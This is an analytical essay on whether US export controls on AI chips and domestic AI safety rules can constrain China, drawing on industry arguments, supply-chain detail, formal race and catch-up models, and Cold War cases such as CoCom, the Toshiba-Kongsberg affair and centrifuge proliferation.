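# Can AI regulation work against rival states with strong manufacturing? The evidence on domestic rules and export controls

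## The argument and the background needed to judge it

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced AI have relied mostly on domestic rules and export controls. A domestic rule is a law or binding standard that a country applies to AI developers within its jurisdiction. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of their models. An export control is a legal limit on sending goods, software, technology or services to named countries, firms or uses. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China.

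A common objection is that neither domestic rules nor export controls work against a rival that can build things for itself. In its strongest form, the argument is that a statute passed in Sacramento or Washington has no force over a laboratory in Hangzhou. Export controls do have effects abroad, but only while the other side can neither make the withheld product nor get it elsewhere. China has enormous factories, plentiful electricity, a large share of the world's AI researchers and a government that treats self-sufficiency in chips as a national priority. On this view, it will soon make whatever Washington withholds. The country that regulated will then have given up time and revenue, and a government it trusts less will have the dangerous systems anyway.

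That argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Domestic rules do not bind foreign developers.
2. Export controls bind only what the rival cannot make or get elsewhere.
3. A state with a strong industrial base can soon make it.
4. Regulation therefore costs the regulating country its lead without lowering the danger.

Hardly anyone disputes that American law does not bind developers in Hangzhou, and withholding a good that is already plentiful achieves nothing, almost by definition. The argument depends mostly on the claim that China will soon make comparable chips itself. The controls achieve little if China needs two years to match the chips Washington withholds, but they may cover the whole period people worry about if it needs ten. Even a short delay would not prove that regulation is a net loss. The objector also has to show that domestic rules slow developers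 meaningfully, and that nobody could do anything useful with the extra time.

Making a good is also a different problem from getting it elsewhere. Chinese firms can replace an American chip with a Chinese one, a different design or another supplier's product (substitution). They can obtain the American chip itself when someone buys it in a sale that looks lawful and then moves it to a forbidden destination (diversion). They can also rent chips in a data center abroad (remote access) or train a model on the outputs of a stronger American one (distillation). A country without a chip factory could still smuggle, rent and distill, so evidence that Chinese firms do these things suggests weak enforcement and is of little use for judging what a manufacturing base can achieve.

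### Who argues what

The best-known objector is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. In Taipei in May 2025, he called the controls "a failure" that had given Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster (Fortune, 2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had dropped from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years (AFP, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*, 2025). The drop is weak evidence on its own, because a ban on Nvidia's best products would cut its share whether or not the Chinese replacements were any good.

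Huang gave a fuller version in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that China makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream chips and has so much spare electricity that it can make up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together. He said China already has enough computing power to build the systems that Americans fear, and that the controls "accelerated their chip industry". Patel asked how Chinese laboratories could want Nvidia's chips so badly and also manage just as well without them. Huang answered that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. He described the market fairly, but in doing so he conceded that the alternatives to Nvidia's chips are worse.

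Huang and Patel's underlying disagreement was about what computing power does. Huang treated it as a threshold that China had already passed, while Patel thought every extra unit helps, both to train a better model and to run more copies of it. In Patel's view, a control can do some good without keeping China below any particular level. Huang does not want equal access either. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate in December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country.

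Several research institutes have reached parts of the same conclusion. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, accepts that the controls briefly set China back but calls them "at best a short-term palliative" because they prompted an all-out drive for self-sufficiency. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) places more emphasis on software, arguing that better algorithms let a laboratory do more with the chips it has. The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, considers each new restriction self-defeating for the reason Huang gives. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applies the objection to domestic restraint.

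The plan Leavy attacked belongs to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amodei accepts a good deal of the objection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". His answer is to use export controls to deny China chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, which would give the democracies a "buffer" that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully while staying ahead. On self-reliance, he holds that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, so selling it chips in the meantime only gives it a boost. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports this by pointing out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls. That timing shows that the ambition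 came before the controls, but not that the controls added nothing to the effort.

By the autumn, Amodei was asking for both a domestic slowdown and export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing AI development at home and asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and remote access. He restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with the condition of "holding the line on export controls". China's commerce ministry rejected the first essay, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

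*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, traces the split between the two camps to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A delay of a year or two matters a great deal if that process will soon give the front-runner a decisive advantage. If its effects arrive gradually, the delay matters much less, and the lost sales and the push toward self-reliance matter more. Both chief executives have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell to China and Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories.

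Few members of Congress currently support the objection. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying on December 3 that the door to China "must be slammed shut". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, criticized Huang's sales there just as hard.

### From a chip design to a running data center

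The debate is mostly about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. Chips are easier to control than expertise or ideas because only a few companies in a few countries can produce advanced AI chips, while researchers change jobs and ideas spread through papers.

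Production starts with design, where American firms lead. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to others, Google and Amazon design their own, and American companies supply much of the software that engineers use to lay out a chip. China is also competent at design. The telecommunications company Huawei designs a line of AI chips called Ascend, although Patel put the Ascend 910C at a third to a half of the Nvidia H200's performance.

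A factory, or fab, then prints the design onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). Newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which has a far shorter wavelength and can draw much finer lines in a single pass. A fab that has only DUV machines can still print fairly fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and adds errors. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines, and Chinese fabs cannot buy them. American, Japanese and Dutch firms also dominate the other tools used to deposit, etch and inspect each layer, but Chinese toolmakers are gaining. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, and reached about 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, according to CSIS figures cited by the Internet Governance Project.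 Advanced Chinese fabs still depend on allied tools, components and servicing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

A foundry is a company that runs fabs to make chips other firms design. TSMC of Taiwan leads the industry, with Samsung of South Korea a distant second. The industry ranks manufacturing by process node, a generation of technology named in nanometers, where a smaller number means denser transistors. It also tracks yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because a fab with poor yield pays for many chips it cannot sell. Patel said that SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, was stuck at 7 nanometers while Nvidia moved to 3 and beyond. Huang replied that chip architecture and networking now matter more than the node, and that China would not stay at 7.

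The United States is also weak at this step. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent, and that factories elsewhere make 90 percent of leading-edge chips. American leverage therefore comes from designs, software and machines. Foreign direct product rules let Washington claim jurisdiction over goods made anywhere with American technology, software or equipment (CNAS, 2026), which is how an American agency can tell a Taiwanese foundry which Chinese customers to refuse. CNAS also notes that the restrictions work only if allies act together, and that none of them wants to be the first to leave the Chinese market.

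An AI processor is of little use without a fast supply of data, so manufacturers place stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the HBM market. According to CSIS, China's share of the world market for memory chips grew from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years, but Anthropic considers China's inability to make HBM at scale one of the country's main weaknesses. Huang told Patel that China had plenty of HBM2, an older generation. Patel replied that the newest memory might be almost ten times as fast.

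Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC leads in the advanced packaging that AI chips require. China also has a large packaging industry, and Huawei reportedly makes the 910C by packaging two processor dies together. Other firms then mount the packages on boards, add networking and cooling, and ship them as servers. Taiwanese manufacturers dominate that work, but many of their factories are in mainland China, and China does this kind of assembly very well.

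China is strongest at the end of the chain, in data centers and the electricity that runs them. Since 2022 a national project has linked the data-rich eastern provinces to energy-rich western ones, and by the end of 2025 its hubs held 80 percent of the country's computing capacity, according to the Internet Governance Project. The United States is short of electricity, and Fortune (2026) reported that Huang described the country's energy supply as a key problem for American AI.

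Cheap electricity can partly make up for weak chips. If a Chinese chip does a third of the work of an American one, a data center needs three of them, and China can probably spare the power. But someone also has to make three processors and three sets of memory, and China is weakest at those steps. Patel concluded that a country with idle power stations gains more from each chip it manages to import. China's lead in mainstream chips is a better argument for Huang's side, because making them trains engineers and supports suppliers, but making older chips in bulk doesn't guarantee the ability to make advanced ones.

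Analysts measure the combined processing power of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. The unit ignores memory speed, so it overstates the performance of chips with slow memory. The compute gap is the ratio of the compute available to American firms to that available to Chinese firms, measured in either a year's production or the installed stock. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors tighter controls, puts the American share of global AI compute at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent, a gap of about five to one in installed stock.

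### The main American controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The main steps were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- **October 2023:** BIS extends the limits to many slower chips and more chipmaking machines.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further machines.
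- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would ration chips across most of the world.
- **March 2025:** The Trump administration blacklists dozens more Chinese entities.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration drops the Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips, including Nvidia's H200.
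- **November 2026:** BIS extends licensing to overseas data centers that rent significant compute to Chinese-owned firms.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents controls on remote access as a way to stop firms from renting what they may not import. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so there is almost no evidence yet about its results.

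For a year after the first controls, Nvidia lawfully sold China slightly slower chips that BIS judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in The Republic of Agora, 2025). Washington then tightened the controls, loosened them and tightened them again. China's progress since 2022 is therefore evidence about a policy that had gaps and kept changing, and some of what looks like Chinese industrial strength may come from American chips.

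### Four meanings of "effective"

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether controls work, because they have different results in mind. The most demanding result is that the rival never gets the capability. Huang argued against this standard when he told Patel that the case for controls required China to "have no compute". Few defenders of the controls claim that they can achieve this.

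A control can also delay the rival. Its success is then measured by how much later China reaches a given capability than it would have without the control, and nobody can observe that difference directly. A policy might delay China for three years but speed up its progress over fifteen years, if the shortage pushes Chinese firms to build an industry they would otherwise have neglected.

Raising the rival's costs is a more modest aim. China may train the same model with three times the chips and a much larger budget. A rich state can often afford that for one important project, but it will have less compute left to run copies of the model or try new ideas.

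The fourth meaning is preserving a lead long enough to use it. A lead is the number of months by which one country's best AI models are ahead of another's. Suppose the lead is L months, export controls add d months and domestic safety rules subtract c months. The regulating country stays ahead as long as L + d − c is above zero. With a six-month lead and no controls, a six-month slowdown for safety testing eliminates the lead. If controls add a year, the same slowdown leaves a lead of one year. If Huang is right that controls speed China up, d eventually turns negative, and the country can slow down less at home before losing its lead. Anthropic estimates the present American lead at several months or more and thinks tighter policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

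The value of a lead that size is also disputed. The Internet Governance Project doubts that six or nine months would decide a conflict between the two countries. A short lead has done some good in at least one case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But a government or company could just as easily use its lead to develop AI faster, and export controls do not prevent that.

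The answer may also depend on the year examined. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to H200 sales, would double the 2027 gap in installed compute from 6:1 to 12:1. Under the same policy, the gap would widen to 17:1 by 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, or shrink to 5:1 if it grows quickly.

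## Theory: when a control can bind a state that makes its own goods

A country can add computing power in four ways. It can import chips lawfully, make them at home, buy smuggled ones or rent capacity in data centers abroad. Its new compute in any year is therefore a sum:

new compute = lawful imports + home production + diverted chips + rented compute

An export ban removes the lawful imports, but the rival's total falls only by the amount that the other three channels do not replace.

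Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival adds 1,000,000 H100e in a year. It imports 400,000 lawfully, makes 300,000, smuggles 100,000 and rents 200,000. Washington then bans the imports. The rival's fabs are already running near capacity and can make only 50,000 more, but smugglers bring in another 100,000 and firms rent another 150,000, so the total falls by just 10 percent. That small drop would be poor evidence that manufacturing had defeated the ban, because the factories replaced only an eighth of the lost imports. If Washington also stops the smuggling and renting, the total falls to the 350,000 that the factories make, 65 percent below the starting point.

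Home production therefore limits what controls can achieve, and this limit matters most once the other channels are shut. That is why Rhodium Group's 2030 estimates for strict enforcement depend heavily on how fast Chinese chip production grows. This calculation leaves out distillation and better algorithms.

### Deny or sell

The size of the rival's home industry depends partly on the controls themselves. Chipmakers learn by making chips, because each production run exposes defects. Their customers help pay for the next factory and write software for their chips. A ban on American chips cuts the rival's supply at once, but it also leaves every customer in the home market to the rival's own producers. Allowing sales gives the rival more compute now but gives its producers less practice.

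Whether a ban or continued sales would leave the rival with less compute depends on how much faster its home industry grows under a ban and how fast the withheld chips would have improved. The same hypothetical rival makes 300,000 H100e a year and imports 400,000. This example ignores smuggling and renting, and assumes that home output would grow by 30 percent a year if American chips stayed on sale.

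| Yearly growth of home output under a ban | Yearly growth of the imports Washington would have allowed | Years until the ban leaves the rival with more new compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 3 |
| 60% | 50% | 8 |
| 40% | 50% | Never |

The first row roughly matches Huang's view. The ban doubles the growth rate of the rival's industry, and the country that imposed it is worse off within three years. The rival's installed stock takes about a year longer to recover because of the chips it missed early on. In the second row, the ban speeds up learning just as much, but American chips keep improving and the rival would have bought more of them each year, so the ban benefits the country that imposed it for eight years. In the last row, the rival's industry never catches up with what the rival could have imported.

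The first two rows also assume that the ban creates the protected market, but Beijing can create one itself. According to the Internet Governance Project, Chinese fabs seeking approval for new capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers since December 2025. If the government forces firms to buy Chinese products anyway, American sales take less practice away from Chinese producers, and a ban gives them less additional practice. Extra customers also do little for a fab that already sells everything it can make. A ban on chips is therefore most likely to backfire when the rival can freely buy the machines to expand production, which is an argument for controlling both chips and machines.

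Selling has a credibility problem too, because a Chinese company deciding whether to build a fab cares about the market it will face years from now. *Technological Rivalry and Optimal Dynamic Policy in an Open Economy* (Bai, Jin and Lu, 2023) finds that a government trying to influence a rival's innovation would use promises about future trade policy if it could commit to them, and would otherwise have to use innovation policy. Washington has tightened and loosened its chip rules several times since 2022, so a promise to keep selling would probably not persuade Chinese firms to stop investing in replacements.

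Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a rough test with less arbitrary numbers. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies, the gap in installed compute peaks at 7:1 in 2027. By 2030 it falls to 5:1 if Chinese production grows slowly and 3:1 if it grows quickly. Under strict denial, the 2030 figures are 17:1 with slow growth and 5:1 with fast growth. The assumption most favorable to selling is that denial guarantees fast growth and selling guarantees slow growth. The 2030 gap is then 5:1 under either policy, but denial keeps it wider until that point. Selling could still leave the wider gap after 2030, because the larger Chinese industry that developed under denial would keep growing.

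Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, modeled this trade-off in a world economy where firms do more research when they expect a larger market, and where knowledge travels with traded goods. Using patent citations from 1996 to 2019, they estimated that a 10 percent rise in trade between two countries goes with roughly 3 to 5 percent more knowledge flowing between them. In the model, they then raised the cost of American exports to China of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chinese research in those sectors increased, as Huang would predict, but not by enough to make up for the knowledge that no longer arrived with the imports, so China's technology in those sectors ended up worse than without the controls. American research fell because American firms had lost customers. Real income dropped by 0.39 percent in China and 0.06 percent in the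 United States.

The best policy in this model depends on what Washington wants. A government that cares only about American income should subsidize exports to China in sectors such as information technology, which would raise real income in both countries. One that also wants China to be poorer should tax those exports so heavily that they stop. Much of the argument between Nvidia and the supporters of controls is a disagreement about these goals. The estimates cover broad groups of goods and mostly predate the AI chip controls. They suggest that the backfire effect can be too small to matter, but they are weaker evidence that this is true for AI chips.

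In other models, controls can backfire more easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a model in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones allow constant evasion, so the best policy lies in between. But early empirical work by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, found that controls deter innovation in the countries they target.

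### What happens when only one side is careful

Domestic rules create a different problem, because a developer that takes more care usually moves more slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

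If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because close competitors can see that cutting corners will decide the race. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42 percent.

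The version with known capabilities is closest to the American and Chinese case, because each side can test the models the other releases. There, the leading team's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its capability advantage over the runner-up. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake.

The formula illustrates the objection to domestic rules, which is that they can backfire when one country regulates alone. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.5 and e is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If the leader's government then requires 0.5 by law, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.2. The regulating country loses the race, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 percent.

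But the model doesn't always support it. If the law requires a safety level of 0.9, the rival can win while keeping its own just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to about 40 percent. The regulating country still loses, but the winner has taken more care. And if export controls first cut the rival's capability from 0.5 to 0.2, the leader can obey the law requiring 0.5 and still win. In this model, export controls let the leader regulate safety without losing, which is essentially Amodei's position.

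In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so no team can react to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and once the more advanced firm passes it, there is a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh study. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and at high levels racing is no longer stable. When they hold back, a firm that has fallen behind still races to catch up, while the leader goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses. A leader can therefore slow down out of self-interest, without any promise from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United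 States and China.

In the 2013 model, more information makes the race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a secret lead before the other responds. The results differ because the newer model lets players react to each other. Governments can also react, so the newer result is probably the better guide here.

Controls could still make the trailing side more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which unsafe moves brought faster progress but a greater risk of a setback for the winner. Players who fell behind made more unsafe moves. The experiment is weak evidence of what Beijing would do, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger American lead makes everyone safer.

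Unlike a company's promise, a national law slows all domestic competitors together. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulated three laboratories going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. They took 18 months when they raced and 69 months under a common rule that suited all three. One laboratory slowing down alone achieved much less. But the simulation has no foreign rival, and a rule that stretches development to almost six years is of little use if a competitor abroad catches up in one year.

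### How long a lead lasts

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its former pace (s now stands for speed, not safety). The rival moves at pace r, measured on the same scale. Each month, the rival closes r − s months of the gap, so the lead lasts

L / (r − s) months, provided that r is greater than s.

If a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, the lead lasts 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months. If the leader's slowdown also cuts the rival to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 24 months. If it cuts the rival to half speed, the rival never catches up. The assumed six-month lead is close to the average American lead of seven months measured by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

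A slowdown in the leading country can also slow the follower, because the follower learns from the leader. Chinese laboratories distill American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If the lead is six months, China would take a year to make six months of progress at its present speed, so its average pace would fall by about half. The paper adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. If they race ahead with weak security, China may steal the results almost immediately, so a slower pace with better security could leave a larger lead.

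The simple formula treats the rival's pace as fixed, although the benefit of copying should shrink as the gap closes. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, took this into account. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by copying. If the leader stops when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

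T = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ months.

A six-month lead gives a catch-up time of twelve months only if about 80 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying. The leader could then slow to roughly a fifth of its former speed and never lose its lead, because the follower's own research would be no faster than that.

This is probably too optimistic. Gan chose the parameters to match AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, and nobody has measured the share that comes from copying. In the fuller version of the model, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. The five-to-one gap in installed compute cited earlier would give China about 20 percent. With that figure, Gan's formula for a follower that copies nothing gives a catch-up time of about nine months, and copying would shorten it. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need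 only 4.4 months. So the compute gap slows the follower in this model, but a leader that halts unilaterally may lose its lead in well under a year.

Gan also compared ways of lengthening the catch-up time from a baseline of twelve months. Slowing the follower's own research by 25 percent, which stands in for chip controls, adds a month and a half, while halving the rate of copying adds almost three months. This ranking depends partly on the assumption that copying matters so much, but it suggests that a government planning to slow its own developers should improve security and limit distillation as well as control chips.

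The timing of a domestic slowdown also matters. AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when systems are most dangerous and most useful for safety research, and its preferred long-run rule is a ceiling on the risk each company may run. In Gan's simulation, with a foreign rival racing, a fixed monthly ceiling lowers the risk from the leader's own program but raises the world's chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The leader slows down near the end, and the rival catches up just as both reach the most dangerous systems. Rules that limit the share of compute spent on research throughout, and reserve a quarter of it for safety, lower the world's chance of catastrophe to 41 percent. AI Futures Project would loosen the ceiling if China sped up, which partly addresses the problem.

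These percentages all assume a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a single program running at full speed, so only the comparisons between them are informative. The comparisons also depend on whether the danger ends once the first country has a safe and very powerful system. If it does, a twelve-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent. If the rival's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 94 percent. Gan's model leaves out how the winner would make the loser's program safe, and a country that regulates alone would need some way to do that.

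### Is a temporary advantage worth having?

The case for a temporary advantage depends on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September that it had drastically sped up AI progress since about the summer of 2026. He also argued that extra time is more valuable than it was in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that another year or two of work could greatly reduce the danger.

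If AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months can become very large. In Gan's simulated 18-month period, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half takes three. A rival three months behind at the end would have made only half of that gain. If the decisive period falls within the first three years, the hypothetical ban in the table can succeed even in its least favorable case, because what the rival's factories make in the tenth year would hardly matter.

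The Internet Governance Project rejects the premise that there is a finish line and sees only incremental gains. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that countries gain power by using a technology across the economy, whoever invents it. If that is right, the ban in the first row of the table is a poor choice. In the second and third rows, a ban would still be worthwhile for much longer, so even on this view, whether to impose one depends on how fast the home industry learns.

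The gradual view also weakens the case against domestic rules. If a lead of six or nine months isn't decisive, a country that spends six months on safety testing gives up little. The objection that regulation loses the lead is strongest when the lead is decisive, which is also when delaying a rival's chips for a few years is most valuable. An objector can consistently argue either that export controls waste sales and hasten Chinese self-reliance or that a domestic slowdown would be a disaster, but it is harder to argue both.

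## Historical cases: computers, centrifuges, satellites and encryption

Whether the hypothetical bans above succeed depends mainly on how fast the rival's industry learns. Governments have tried to withhold goods from capable rivals several times since 1945, and these attempts provide some evidence of how long that learning takes. The four cases in this section range from mainframe computers, which the Soviet bloc spent decades trying to match, to encryption software, which anyone could copy for almost nothing.

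### Soviet computers

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on what they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s its lists covered powerful computers, chipmaking equipment and computer-guided machine tools. In the National Academies' 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*, an expert panel judged that controls were an appropriate policy when countries ran them jointly. The National Academies said the aim was to deny the Soviet Union militarily useful technology "or at least to delay" its arrival.

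The Soviet Union had the industrial capacity to build nuclear weapons, space rockets and several respectable computers of its own, including the BESM-6 of the 1960s. But its computers came in many incompatible designs with little shared software. Late in that decade, the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, the standard American mainframe, so that Soviet users could run the large stock of programs written for IBM machines.

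IBM began delivering the System/360 in 1965. The first Soviet-bloc copies appeared in about 1972, two years after IBM announced its successor. Copying saved design work, but engineers were always reproducing a machine that IBM was about to replace. They also needed chips, and even with the layout of a Western chip, a Soviet factory still needed clean rooms, pure materials and precise equipment to make it well. In 1988 American experts estimated that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind the West in many computer technologies.

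The lag of five to ten years after almost four decades of controls was long, but it is better read as the combined effect of the CoCom embargo and the Soviet economic system. Soviet factory managers answered to planners and had little reason to please customers or take risks on new products. The country was also behind in cars and household appliances, which the West was mostly willing to sell.

Some companies also evaded the embargo. In the best-known case, Soviet buyers wanted milling machines that could cut very quiet submarine propellers, but no CoCom member could legally sell them these machines. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, wanted the $17 million contract and worked with the Norwegian firm Kongsberg to get around the rules, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Toshiba Machine supplied the milling equipment in 1983 and 1984, Kongsberg made the computerized controllers,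 and managers arranged for false reports to the Japanese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. An inquiry by the parent company's lawyers later found that Toshiba Machine's top management had knowingly authorized the sale.

Toshiba Machine's punishment cost it far more than the contract was worth. Japan barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, and King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* puts the lost exports at over $100 million, or 12 percent of the company's total exports. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company.

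How much the Soviet navy gained is less clear. American defense officials first said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that officials later contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba maintained that the Soviets already had the technology, and pointed to French equipment found in the Soviet Union.

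Other alleged leaks involved chipmaking directly. Congressional sources described intelligence reports that Toshiba had sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979 and East Germany a more advanced assembly line in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. The CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls the evidence of such transfers strong but not conclusive. If the reports were right, the Soviet bloc obtained whole production lines and still stayed years behind. A chip factory needs spare parts, materials, experienced staff and new equipment every few years, and a single illegal purchase provides little of that.

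Export controls imposed substantial costs on the West. A National Academies panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. The costs included lost sales, which could lead American firms to invest and innovate less. The panel measured the benefits by how far the controls prevented or delayed Soviet military advances, and by how much the West saved as a result.

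Holding the alliance together took constant effort. The United States at first had enormous leverage because it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949. That aid fell sharply after 1955, just as Western Europe's trade with the East was growing. *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (Mastanduno, 1990) describes a lasting disagreement in which American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than their allies. Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* nevertheless treats CoCom as real cooperation and attributes much of it to American leadership. *Export Controls*, a critical study of the American system, argues that the effort had become increasingly futile because other countries also made powerful computers and computer-guided machine tools, and their governments approved sales more quickly.

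### Uranium centrifuges

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter isotope, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, from the heavier one. The same machines can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The United States saw this danger early and in 1960 persuaded every centrifuge program in the West to classify its research, including the West German and Dutch programs, which had been working in the open for commercial reasons.

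The secrecy came too late. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union had captured and put to work on centrifuges, had already rebuilt the Soviet machine in Virginia under an American government contract. The government released his reports to the public between 1958 and 1960. Within a decade, nine countries had working centrifuge programs.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, used the history of twenty countries to argue that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or export-controlled parts. Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* reports that programs without foreign help took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to develop a centrifuge ready for mass production. The American and British programs each took about 15 months, with no more than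 15 technical staff and the kind of equipment found in a college machine shop. Australia's program was the slowest, at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

Mass production was not much harder. About 5,000 simple machines can make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. A workshop with 15 to 30 workers could build them in a year by producing 20 a day, and Kemp estimates that the machines would cost less than $10 million in 2012 prices. The British program hired unskilled workers for its assembly line and drove its first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers. Export controls on a part can do little when ordinary audio equipment can replace it.

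These figures measure only the time to a usable centrifuge, and a bomb takes longer. The twenty countries all succeeded, so the average leaves out any that tried and gave up.

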